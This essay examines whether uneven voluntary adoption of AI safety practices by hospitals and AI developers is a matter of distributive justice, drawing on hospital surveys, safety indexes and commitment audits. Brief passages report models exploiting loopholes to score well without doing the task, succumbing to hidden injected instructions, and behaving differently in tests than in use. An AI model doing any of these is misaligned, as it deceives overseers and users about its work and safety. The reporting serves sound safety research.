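# Distributive justice and the voluntary adoption of AI safety practices by organisations

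## When is unequal adoption of AI safety practices a question of justice?

An AI safety practice is anything an organisation does to find or reduce harm from an AI system, such as testing, monitoring, securing or documenting it, or letting outsiders audit it. Laws in a few places require a few of these practices. Otherwise, organisations decide for themselves which to adopt, and their choices vary widely. One hospital may check a new diagnostic tool against its own patients' records before using it, while the hospital in the next county starts using the same tool the day it arrives.

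Distributive justice is the part of ethics about how a society should share out benefits and burdens, and among whom. It is not obvious whether the uneven spread of AI safety practices is a question of distributive justice. Philosophers have debated income for decades but have said very little about which organisations are able to test their software, so answering the question means taking theories developed for other cases and seeing how far they fit.

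### Safety practices, and who chooses them

A developer is an organisation that builds an AI model or system. A deployer is an organisation, such as a hospital, bank or employer, that uses one in its own work.

Developers' best-known practice is testing a model before release. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, describes two forms. In a capability evaluation, testers check whether a model has dangerous skills, such as helping with a cyberattack. In red-teaming, a group of people acts as attackers and looks for ways around the model's safeguards. The results can change what a company does. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

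The central practice for a deployer is local evaluation, which means testing an AI system on the deployer's own data and population. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, a study based on hospitals' survey answers, counts checking a tool's accuracy, checking it for bias, and monitoring it once it is in use as local evaluation.

Even if a vendor has tested an AI tool, a hospital has reason to test it again, because a tool that works on one set of patients can fail on another. Epic, an American company that sells electronic health records, also sells a model that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection and a leading cause of death in US hospitals. Researchers score such models by how likely they are to rank a patient who will develop sepsis above one who will not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. According to *Patient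 Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside checks of Epic's first version produced scores from 0.47 to 0.83. Some of that spread may come from differences in how researchers did the scoring. But *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which followed the second version through 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems, also found considerable variation between institutions, with scores from 0.82 to 0.92, and advises hospitals that install the model to check it locally.

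Calling a practice voluntary means only that no law requires it. A rural hospital with no data analyst is legally free to choose whether to evaluate its AI tools, but it may not have a reasonable chance of evaluating them.

The line between voluntary and legally required practices is also shifting. Bengio and colleagues call AI risk management "largely voluntary" but note that a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law. California, for example, now has transparency requirements for developers' safety frameworks. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (Gulamali, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists the American rules that apply to hospitals that deploy AI, including a 2024 Colorado act with impact-assessment duties for developers and deployers of high-risk systems, and a federal anti-discrimination provision that makes users of AI legally responsible for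 managing its risks. A hospital can therefore be legally responsible for a discriminatory result and still have considerable choice about how it tests its systems.

Uptake is the share of organisations that take up a practice or programme when offered it. It excludes organisations that were never offered it, so uptake can be high even when coverage is very patchy.

### Two hospitals and one warning tool

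Suppose two hospitals buy the same AI tool, which alerts staff when a patient is about to deteriorate. The numbers here are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Each year, 5,000 patients deteriorate at Hospital A and 1,000 at Hospital B. Without local evaluation, the tool misses 80 of every 1,000 such patients at A and 120 of every 1,000 at B. Local evaluation would halve the misses at either hospital for $200,000, but only A pays for it.

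| | Misses per 1,000 at A | Misses per 1,000 at B | Patients missed in a year, both hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither evaluates | 80 | 120 | 520 |
| Only A evaluates | 40 | 120 | 320 |
| Both evaluate | 40 | 60 | 260 |

A's decision doubles the gap between the hospitals, from 40 misses per 1,000 to 80. It also spares 200 of A's patients a miss each year and changes nothing for patients at B. Anyone who calls the middle row unjust has to explain what is wrong with an outcome that is better for some people, and worse for nobody, than the row above.

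Price also matters, because evaluation costs about the same whatever the size of the organisation and so is a greater burden for the small hospital. Based on a single year's patients, A pays $1,000 for each miss it avoids, while B would pay about $3,300.

Real tools can do far worse than this. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* lists studies in which Epic's Deterioration Index caught between 24% and 50% of cases, and so missed at least 500 in every 1,000. Staff can reduce misses by lowering the score that triggers the alarm, but a larger share of alerts will then be false. The review includes figures from Edelson's 2024 study, in which an alarm set at 54 caught 24% of cases and one set at 41 caught 50%. At the higher setting, 14 in 100 alerts were real, compared with only 6 in 100 at the lower one. The invented case ignores false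 alarms, but a real hospital would have to take them into account.

### What a claim of distributive justice has to state

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* entry distinguishes principles of justice by what is distributed, who receives it, and on what basis. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) similarly describes a distribution rule as one that gives an amount R of some good to a recipient X if and only if X has attribute Y. Rival theories of justice differ over Y, which might be need, desert or having less than others.

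Whether the difference between the two hospitals is unfair depends on which good, recipients and rule we choose. If the good is the opportunity to buy an evaluation, the recipients are hospitals, and the rule is that everyone faces the same price, then the distribution is fair, because either hospital could have bought an evaluation for $200,000. If the good is protection against a missed deterioration, the recipients are patients, and the rule is equal protection for equal need, then the rule is broken, because B's patients run three times the risk that A's do. The rate of uptake also depends on whether we count hospitals or patients, since half of the hospitals adopted the practice but five in six of the patients are in a hospital that did. Many disagreements about fairness in AI may arise because each side has a different good, set of recipients or rule in mind.

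A more basic objection is that nobody here is distributing anything, because two organisations simply made separate purchasing decisions. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) offers a reply. Gabriel, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, draws on the American philosopher John Rawls, who held that principles of distributive justice govern a society's major institutions and leave people fairly free elsewhere. Gabriel reads these principles as applying to an AI system on two grounds. The system may operate where many separate choices, left alone, would add up to inequalities that threaten people's equal standing, and it may deeply and pervasively affect people's life chances. His own examples include bail, welfare and credit.

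The second ground could plausibly cover a hospital alarm that determines whether a nurse arrives in time, though this extends his argument. It does not cover a shop's product recommendations.

Gabriel also derives a duty on those who develop and deploy such systems to test them beforehand and explain in plain terms how they perform. This comes close to the question about the hospitals, but the duty follows from the idea that citizens must be able to know and accept how their institutions work. B could meet it by testing the tool and publishing the miss rate of 120 per 1,000, without changing the tool. A further argument is needed to show that B owes its patients fewer misses.

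The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry maintains that keeping the present arrangement is itself a choice among the possible distributions, so governments cannot avoid choosing by citing disagreement about what is fair, as they sometimes do. This seems right, and it applies to a government that leaves AI safety practices voluntary. But it establishes only that the voluntary arrangement needs a defence, and there may be a good one.

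### When a difference becomes an inequity

Any difference between groups is an inequality, but only an unfair one is an inequity. The distinction comes from public health, where Whitehead's *The concepts and principles of equity and health* (1992) separated inevitable differences in health from those that are unnecessary and unfair.

Much unequal adoption is harmless by this standard. A firm that uses AI only to schedule its cleaning crews wrongs nobody by skipping the tests that a hospital ought to run, because the tests would prevent much less harm there. Judging whether unequal adoption is unjust therefore requires knowing how much risk each organisation's system creates, as well as which practices each has adopted.

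The misses at hospital B are avoidable, so they may be unfair. B's managers could avoid half of them for $200,000. But if they could find that sum only by closing a ward, it is less natural to blame them than to blame the vendor who sold an untested tool to a small hospital, or the state that funds the hospital. Avoidable differences are also not always unfair. People accept many of them, including many that result from how different towns choose to spend their money.

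### Three complaints

Three parties could object to the way things stand between A and B, and their objections are about different goods.

Hospital B might say that it never had a real chance to be careful. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) lists what local evaluation of hospital AI takes, which is money, people who can analyse the data, and enough patients for the result to mean anything. Large academic centres have these more often than small or safety-net hospitals do. There are also barriers besides money. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes outside evaluators who depend on developers for access to models and can face legal threats for probing them, in a field concentrated in well-resourced settings. B's complaint is about how the means of being careful are distributed among organisations. But B did not have to buy the tool, and *Moving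 beyond the benchmarks* itself asks whether AI belongs in places that lack the resources to evaluate it safely. It is also doubtful that a hospital, as opposed to the people in it, can be a victim of injustice.

Hospital A also has a grievance. It spent $200,000 that B kept, and if the two compete for patients or staff, its caution has put it at a disadvantage. The competitive pressure is probably stronger among AI developers, since a company that tests for another two months releases two months later. Bengio and colleagues write that the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of managing risk. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI could learn from past disasters in other industries, argues that incentives routinely undermine safety practices that rest on voluntary commitments. The complaint is that careful organisations carry more than their share of the burden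 of protecting the public. However, these are claims about incentives, and how much ground a careful organisation loses to its competitors still has to be measured. If it loses very little, the injustice is also very small.

B's patients did not choose the tool, and most of them do not know that it exists. They may not have chosen the hospital either, if an ambulance took them there. They bear third-party risk, which is risk that falls on people who did not make the decision that created it. The third parties affected by an AI developer's decisions can be even further removed, such as the victims of a cyberattack carried out with a model they have never used. Bielick and colleagues call it perverse that the hospitals least able to evaluate AI serve the patients who most need the protection.

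This looks like the most serious of the three complaints, because it concerns injury and death. It is also the easiest to confuse with a claim of corrective justice, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general entry on justice contrasts with distributive justice. Corrective justice deals with what a wrongdoer owes to the person wronged. A patient injured by B's negligence can demand a remedy from B, and would have that claim even if A did not exist. The distributive complaint is about how risk is distributed across both hospitals before anyone is harmed.

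The complaints can also conflict. B has a complaint of its own but is also the target of its patients' complaint. Making every hospital pay for the same evaluation could satisfy A, but B might be unable to afford it.

### The practice has to work

All of this holds only if the practice works, because otherwise unequal uptake deprives no one of anything. Suppose that local evaluation made no difference to the misses. The tool would still miss 80 per 1,000 at one hospital and 120 at the other, and B's patients would have lost nothing through B's refusal to pay. A would have spent $200,000, and B would have been wiser not to.

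For a practice to work, the test must find a fault, someone must act on the finding, and the change must reduce harm. The sepsis studies are decent evidence that there are faults to find, but much weaker evidence that anyone acts on the findings or that the changes reduce harm. Gulamali and colleagues report that the same decision-support tool, with workflows fitted to local conditions, cut sepsis deaths in one setting and had no effect in another. This does not show that a better evaluation would have made the tool effective in the second setting.

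The evidence on developers' practices is thinner. Bengio and colleagues judge that there is still limited evidence that AI risk management works in the real world, partly because there is so little incident reporting. They also warn that failing to find problems through red-teaming does not show that the risk is low, and that models increasingly behave differently in tests than in use. A test can therefore give false reassurance, and customers of a company that ran it may be no safer than customers of a company that did not.

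The patients' complaint is also stronger when the practice is more effective. If evaluation prevented a tenth of the misses at B instead of half, B's decision would result in 12 additional missed deteriorations a year rather than 60, and preventing each one would cost the hospital nearly $17,000.

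## How unequal is adoption among AI developers?

AI developers differ widely in the safety practices they adopt, or at least in the ones they disclose. Most of the evidence comes from two assessments. In 2025 four researchers checked whether 16 companies had kept promises they made to the White House, and in 2026 a panel of experts graded nine companies. Both groups relied mainly on documents the companies had chosen to publish, so it is hard to tell whether a company with a low score lacks safety practices or just doesn't disclose them.

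### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies that build the most capable AI models. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains. One indicator is whether a company lets independent experts test a model before its release. Seven outside reviewers gave letter grades in the domains closest to their expertise and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Using the American scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, the institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domain scores. This edition, published in July 2026, is the newest on the institute's home page.

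| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
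| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The letter grades make some gaps look bigger than they are. Only 0.22 points separate Alibaba Cloud's D- from xAI's F, less than the 0.38 between Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's 2.28 is so close to a grade boundary that the report lists it as a C in the table and a C+ in the text. But Anthropic and Mistral are 2.33 points apart, more than half of the scale.

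Companies differ most in governance and accountability, where grades run from B to F. This domain covers whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit and whether its staff can safely report a danger. Companies differ least in existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of future systems that match or exceed human abilities. The best grade there is a D+, and six companies got an F. If only the size of the gap mattered, existential safety would be the industry's best domain, although the reviewers judged even the constructive efforts in it "entirely inadequate".

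The number of companies that follow a particular practice is easier to interpret than an average grade. According to the Future of Life Institute, five of the nine companies have published a safety framework, a document setting out how a company will manage risks as its models become more capable. Some of the five were preparing for legal deadlines in the United States and Europe, so not all of this adoption was voluntary. The other four, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, have no framework. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. For the flagship models the institute examined, no company ran a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on how much a model helps people to do harm.

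Almost no company has a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, though a White House task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Two companies can also adopt the same practice to very different depths, which a count does not show. The reviewers praised OpenAI's outside testing, but OpenAI offers its testers payment, and it disclosed that they finished only after the model had been broadly used inside the company for a period. Any danger to or from those users during that period therefore came before the test was complete.

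The gap between the highest and lowest scores has grown from 1.69 points in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), to 2.19 points among the same eight companies. The top three companies' scores hardly changed, Meta gained 0.22 points, and xAI and DeepSeek each lost more than half a point. Part of the change may be due to differences in measurement. The institute added two indicators, on military use and on how companies respond to serious incidents, and xAI answered the institute's survey for the previous edition but not for this one.

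### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to red-team their models, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish what their models can and cannot do.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies on what they had disclosed about keeping these promises. The team split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, giving a point only where they found a public document from the company showing it had done what it promised. They agreed on 75.6% of the pairs, and the team settled the rest by discussion.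 The evidence ends on 31 December 2024, so the scores may be badly out of date for any particular company.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), and Apple lowest, with 13.3%. The published paper gives the average as 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results, while the 16 scores it lists average 52.5%. By any of these figures, the average company showed evidence for a little over half of what it had promised.

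The companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17%. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies got no points. (The results section also gives an average of 22.9%, which does not fit the paper's counts.) However, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a company may have good security reasons for keeping its protections private. Some of the 16 also largely do not develop models, so they have few weights to protect. In another category, companies scored higher when the commitment did not apply to them. Fourteen got full points for marking AI-made images and audio, many because they make neither.

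The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while those that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Extra time probably doesn't explain the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the early signatories' ordinary business better.

Scores are more closely related to membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, than to the date of signing. The forum's six members are the six highest scorers, and all six signed in July 2023. The only other company that signed then, the start-up Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the average of the September group. Members averaged 74.4% and the other ten companies 40.7%. Membership was enough to earn a point for sharing information about risks, but one point in 30 accounts for little of that difference. The forum publishes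 technical guidance that may help members keep their promises, but companies already doing this work may also be more likely to join.

### Practice and disclosure

A company can score badly because it does not do something or because it does not publish what it does. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that the two are difficult to tell apart, and it assumes that companies' official reports are true because it cannot check them. The White House scores have the same weakness. For instance, Salesforce says it has a programme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws. The programme may cover its AI systems, but Wang and colleagues gave the company no point because it does not specify that.

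Five of the nine companies in the Index answered the institute's survey, and they are the top five in the table. Answering may have raised their grades, or companies with more to report may have been more willing to answer. Answering did not guarantee a good grade, since Z.ai answered and finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not. Disclosure also counts directly towards the overall score, because information sharing is one of the six domains and answering the survey is one of its ten indicators.

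The grades also depend on the reviewers' judgement, because the indicators have no fixed weights and two experts could reasonably grade the same evidence differently. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far the experts disagreed. The choice of indicators is open to dispute as well. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company could fairly regard that endorsement as a political position rather than a safety practice.

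Testing the models directly avoids the problem of disclosure. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from 17 sets of tests run by the start-up Gray Swan. One measured how often models exploit loopholes to score well without really doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In another, attackers hid malicious instructions in material the model had to process. Two other Google models did best, and attackers succeeded against one of them, Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% of the time. An open model from the chip company Nvidia did worst, at 94.3%.

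These results suggest that there are large differences in safety regardless of what the companies disclose. They do not closely follow the Index's ranking, since Google's models appear near both ends. But Gray Swan measured how models behave, and a model can behave well even if its developer has no whistleblowing policy and allows no outside testing.

Comparing companies by what they publish may become harder. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's research institute HAI, finds that leading developers are disclosing less and that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report.

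There is even less evidence about whether voluntary commitments change what companies do. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but this count does not show whether the companies followed them. The White House did not set up a way to monitor the commitments it secured. A company that red-teamed its models in 2024 may have been doing so before it signed, and would get the same point as a company that started because of its promise. Bengio and colleagues note that governments facing this sort of gap may lock in measures that do not work if they act early, and may leave people exposed if they wait for better evidence.

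### Do resources explain the differences?

Richer AI developers do not always adopt more safety practices. Anthropic, which tops the Index, had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Zvi in *AI #190*, an issue of a weekly newsletter on AI. Comparable figures for all nine companies are hard to find because several are privately owned, but Google and Meta are much bigger businesses than Anthropic and both score lower. Alibaba Cloud, which belongs to one of China's largest companies, got a D-, and xAI, which has raised billions of dollars from investors, got an F. Z.ai has far less money behind it than Meta but got a better grade for current harms, which covers models' results on safety tests and companies' records of real incidents.

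The White House scores contain similar exceptions. Apple and Nvidia, two of the most valuable companies in the world, scored 13.3% and 50.0%, while Anthropic, a much smaller company at the time, scored 80.0%.

These exceptions are weaker than they look. Apple signed only five months before the period covered by the evidence ended, and Nvidia makes most of its money from chips. A rich parent company can also give its AI safety staff a small budget. The relevant figure is each company's spending on safety work, which companies rarely publish.

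Nine companies are too few to settle the question, even with perfect financial data. The correlation between revenue and grade would have to reach about 0.67, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Also, the institute mainly chose companies that have, or recently had, some of the most capable models, which are very expensive to build. None of the nine is short of money in the way that a small start-up is, so their grades provide almost no evidence about whether a lack of money prevents small developers from testing their models.

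Lack of money cannot explain why companies skip the cheap practices. Writing and publishing a whistleblowing policy takes some lawyers' time, which any of the nine companies could afford, yet seven have not done it. A human uplift trial is much more expensive because it needs many participants and careful supervision, but even the richest companies ran none for the models in question.

Resources may matter more for practices of intermediate cost. Testing a model for a wide range of dangerous abilities takes specialists in biology, cybersecurity and other fields, and the three leading companies do this far better than Mistral and DeepSeek. Those two might fairly say that they lack the resources to match Google's testing, but a lack of resources would not excuse their publishing no safety framework.

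### Priorities, incentives and national setting

Some companies seem to care less about these risks. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and it reports that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of advanced AI. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral responded that the institute's Index does not suit the way the company develops AI. Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify.

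Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. One asks whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is much harder to prevent when users have their own copy of the model. But a company with open models can still publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy, and Mistral has published neither.

Commercial incentives probably also explain part of the pattern. All 16 companies in the White House study reported what their models can do, which also helps to sell the models. Only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme for detecting insider threats. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave a government institute direct access to their models for risk assessment, and no company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Competition can also undo practices that a company has already adopted. The top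 four companies in the Index have all weakened earlier pledges to pause development, some by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

A company's country affects how it presents itself. Chinese developers work under national laws, local rules and technical standards, while American and European developers are more used to publishing their own voluntary policies. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of China's rules so that they would not mark Chinese companies down simply for following different habits. It still concluded that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership.

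Nationality cannot explain most of the spread, though. The five American-owned companies' scores run from 2.66 to 0.65, nearly as wide a range as for all nine. Mistral came last even though it is based in the European Union, which regulates AI safety more than most places do.

The differences among these nine companies therefore seem to result more from choice than from a lack of money, at least for the cheaper practices. Unlike Hospital B, which could say that it never had a real chance to evaluate its warning tool, a company that can afford to train a frontier model cannot say that it never had a real chance to publish a whistleblowing policy.

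## Does adoption by organisations that use AI follow their resources?

Organisations that use AI vary much more in size and wealth than the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's Index. They range from banks with their own research departments to rural hospitals with two dozen beds, so some could claim more plausibly than the developers that they cannot afford safety practices.

The best evidence comes from American hospitals. The American Hospital Association surveys them about their software, and since 2023 it has asked whether they test their AI. Richer hospitals test more, and hospitals in a larger group test far more than independent ones, but the surveys do not establish that money is the reason.

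### Local evaluation in US hospitals

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues analysed the answers of 2,425 hospitals to the 2023 survey. *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, which estimate, for example, a patient's risk of deteriorating or of missing an appointment. Of those hospitals, 61% evaluated their models for accuracy on their own data and 44% evaluated them for bias, that is, whether a model works worse for some groups of patients than for others.

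According to Healthcare Dive, hospitals were more likely to evaluate models locally if they had high operating margins (the share of revenue left after running costs), belonged to multi-hospital systems, or had developed their own models. The last is unsurprising, since a hospital that can build a model already employs people who can test one. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas were less likely to use predictive models at all.

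*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 82% of AI-using hospitals evaluated models for accuracy in 2024, 74% evaluated them for bias, and 79% monitored or evaluated them after introducing them. These figures are much higher than Nong's for 2023, but they include hospitals that evaluated only a few of their models, while Nong's appear to count only hospitals that evaluated most or all of them. Chang and colleagues give both counts for both years.

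| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, at least a few models | 80% | 82% |
| Accuracy, most or all models | 63% | 71% |
| Bias, at least a few models | 73% | 74% |
| Bias, most or all models | 44% | 57% |
| Monitoring, at least a few models | not asked | 79% |
| Monitoring, most or all models | not asked | 58% |

The share of hospitals doing any evaluation barely changed, but the share evaluating all or most of their models grew by 8 percentage points for accuracy and 13 for bias. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) separately analysed the same two surveys and found almost the same figures for "all or most". The survey first asked about monitoring in 2024, so no trend can be measured for it.

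In 2024, 15% of hospitals replied "don't know" about accuracy and 21% about bias, although the survey is meant for the person who knows most about the hospital's health software. If that person does not know whether anyone has tested the hospital's AI, the hospital seems unlikely to be acting on the results.

The surveys may also make hospitals as a group look better than they are. Only 51% replied in 2024, and Huang and colleagues found that those that did not were more often small, rural and independent. Both teams gave extra weight to replies from the kinds of hospital that tended not to answer, but this helps only if, for example, the small rural hospitals that replied are like those that did not.

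### Which hospitals improved

The improvement between 2023 and 2024 was very uneven. The next table gives Chang and colleagues' figures by type of AI-using hospital. These figures appear to count the hospitals that evaluated most or all of their models.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
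| Under 100 beds | 61% | 65% | 41% | 52% |
| 400 beds or more | 65% | 74% | 45% | 61% |
| Rural | 57% | 60% | 37% | 50% |
| Urban | 65% | 75% | 47% | 61% |
| Government-owned | 55% | 53% | 35% | 43% |
| Non-profit | 60% | 72% | 38% | 55% |
| For-profit | 85% | 83% | 85% | 83% |

The gap in accuracy testing between system members and independent hospitals grew from 22 points to 35, because the system members improved while the independents fell slightly. That fall is probably noise, since only about 170 independents in the 2024 sample used predictive AI. Hospital size on its own mattered much less. The largest hospitals were only 4 points ahead of the smallest in 2023, which could easily be due to chance, and 9 points ahead in 2024.

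Part of the system members' lead may come from the wording of the question, which asks about evaluation with data from "your hospital or health system". A hospital in a chain of twenty can answer yes because head office tested the model on the whole chain's records, even if nobody checked how it performed in that hospital. An independent hospital has no head office to do the test for it. Epic's sepsis model scored quite differently from one institution to another, so a test on pooled records could miss a failure at one of them.

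Independent hospitals are also much less likely to use AI, and a hospital without AI has nothing to evaluate. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86% of system members. Hospitals that used it but did not report checking most of their models for accuracy made up about 22% of all independent hospitals and 21% of all system members (each group's rate of use multiplied by the share of its users that did not report these checks). The same calculation gives 21% for the smallest hospitals and 25% for the largest.

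This complicates the patients' complaint. Patients at independent hospitals have much less protection than other patients when their hospital uses AI. But when we include patients whose hospitals don't use it, those at independent hospitals seem about as likely as others to encounter poorly checked AI, at least if we count hospitals rather than patients. They are also more likely to miss any benefits the tools bring.

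### Generative AI

US hospitals have adopted generative AI, which produces new text or images, much faster than they adopted predictive models. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of 2,203 hospitals used generative AI in 2025, while 69% used predictive AI. The most common use of generative AI, reported by 73% of hospitals, was drafting a clinical note from a recording of the consultation.

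The previous year's estimate of 31.5%, from *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, covered only tools built into a hospital's electronic records. The 2025 figure for the same tools is 61%, so their use nearly doubled in a year.

Resources still predict adoption. After adjusting for other characteristics, Richwine and colleagues found that the fifth of hospitals with the highest operating margins were 11 percentage points more likely than the rest to use generative AI, and that hospitals belonging to a health system were 16 percentage points more likely to use it than independent hospitals. The gap may be narrowing. Critical access hospitals, which are very small and remote, were 8 percentage points less likely than other hospitals to use predictive AI, but the difference for generative AI was small enough that it could be due to chance.

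However, the 2025 results cover adoption but not evaluation. The best available clue is how hospitals already using generative AI in 2024 had handled their predictive models. Hospitals that checked most of their models for accuracy and bias and also monitored them were 12 percentage points less likely than hospitals with only one of these practices to be using generative AI already, rather than planning to start within a year. Hospitals with high margins were 6 percentage points more likely to be using it already. Wealthier hospitals therefore seem to adopt the tools sooner, while hospitals that evaluate thoroughly seem to adopt them later, perhaps because they wait for better evidence.

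### Whether money is the cause

Hospitals with high operating margins may evaluate their software because they can afford to. But good managers could produce both the high margin and the testing, in which case giving a badly managed hospital more money would not lead it to test its software. Nong's team recommends financial incentives and technical support, among other measures, but its survey cannot show that they would work. To find out, someone would have to fund evaluation at some hospitals and compare them with similar hospitals that got no such funding.

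Money may not fully explain which organisations adopt safety practices. Becker's Hospital Review's *Academic medical centers grapple with AI governance* describes interviews with 17 people at 13 academic medical centres, which found wide variation in how the centres oversee AI. Only some had explicit and thorough procedures, although academic centres are generally the hospitals with the most expertise. The interviews ended in January 2023, so those centres may have changed considerably since.

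Nong and her colleagues also suggest reasons why hospitals might skip evaluation. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, these include cost and a lack of technical capacity, but also underestimating the harm, having no financial incentive, and believing that nobody requires evaluation. A hospital that thinks its tool is harmless will not test it, however much money it has. The survey did not measure how many hospitals each reason applies to.

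The surveys are even less informative about patients, because they record whether a hospital evaluated its models but not what it found or did next. A hospital that kept using a deterioration alarm after finding that it missed half of all cases would count as having evaluated it, just like a hospital that fixed the alarm. The 35-point gap between system members and independents is therefore a gap in reported testing, and how much it harms patients is unknown.

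### Firms outside healthcare

Surveys of other industries are less useful for this question because they rarely compare firms by size. The Australian research company Fifth Quadrant runs a Responsible AI Index, and the government's National AI Centre sponsored the 2025 edition. Any organisation can assess itself with an online version, which gives a score out of 100, with up to 20 points for each of five dimensions, including fairness.

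Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports an average score of 44 for the nearly 250 organisations that completed the self-assessment. The 31% in the lowest group averaged 16, and the 21% in the highest averaged 81. A gap this wide is consistent with a large effect of resources but doesn't establish one, because the article does not break the scores down by firm size or revenue. Fifth Quadrant argues that 44 fairly represents the whole country because the 2025 Index average was 43. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both averages are based on self-reported data.

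The Australian organisations had mostly adopted practices that are cheap and visible. Just over half had engaged their leaders on responsible AI and 45% had set up a committee, but only 20% had robust processes for noticing when a live system gets worse or causes unexpected harm, and 21% gave the public a way to seek redress. Cost could explain the pattern, since a committee meeting is cheaper than continuous monitoring, but so could a preference for practices that look good to outsiders.

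Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, a survey of 303 people who work in product management, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada. About 47% had taken steps to protect data privacy, 25% had audited a generative AI tool, and 14% had done red-teaming or other adversarial testing. When asked what made responsible use difficult, 46% mentioned a lack of resources or tools. But 77% mentioned a lack of clarity about what responsibility means, so for many of them resources were not the only problem, and may not have been the main one.

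Smith and colleagues' survey compared people at firms of similar size in the same industry. The odds of adopting each practice were between 1.9 and 4.4 times as high where leaders were committed to responsible AI. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that adoption depends only on firm size. It is weaker evidence that leaders' commitment causes adoption, because the same person reported both the commitment and the practices, and people who care about safety may be more likely to notice both.

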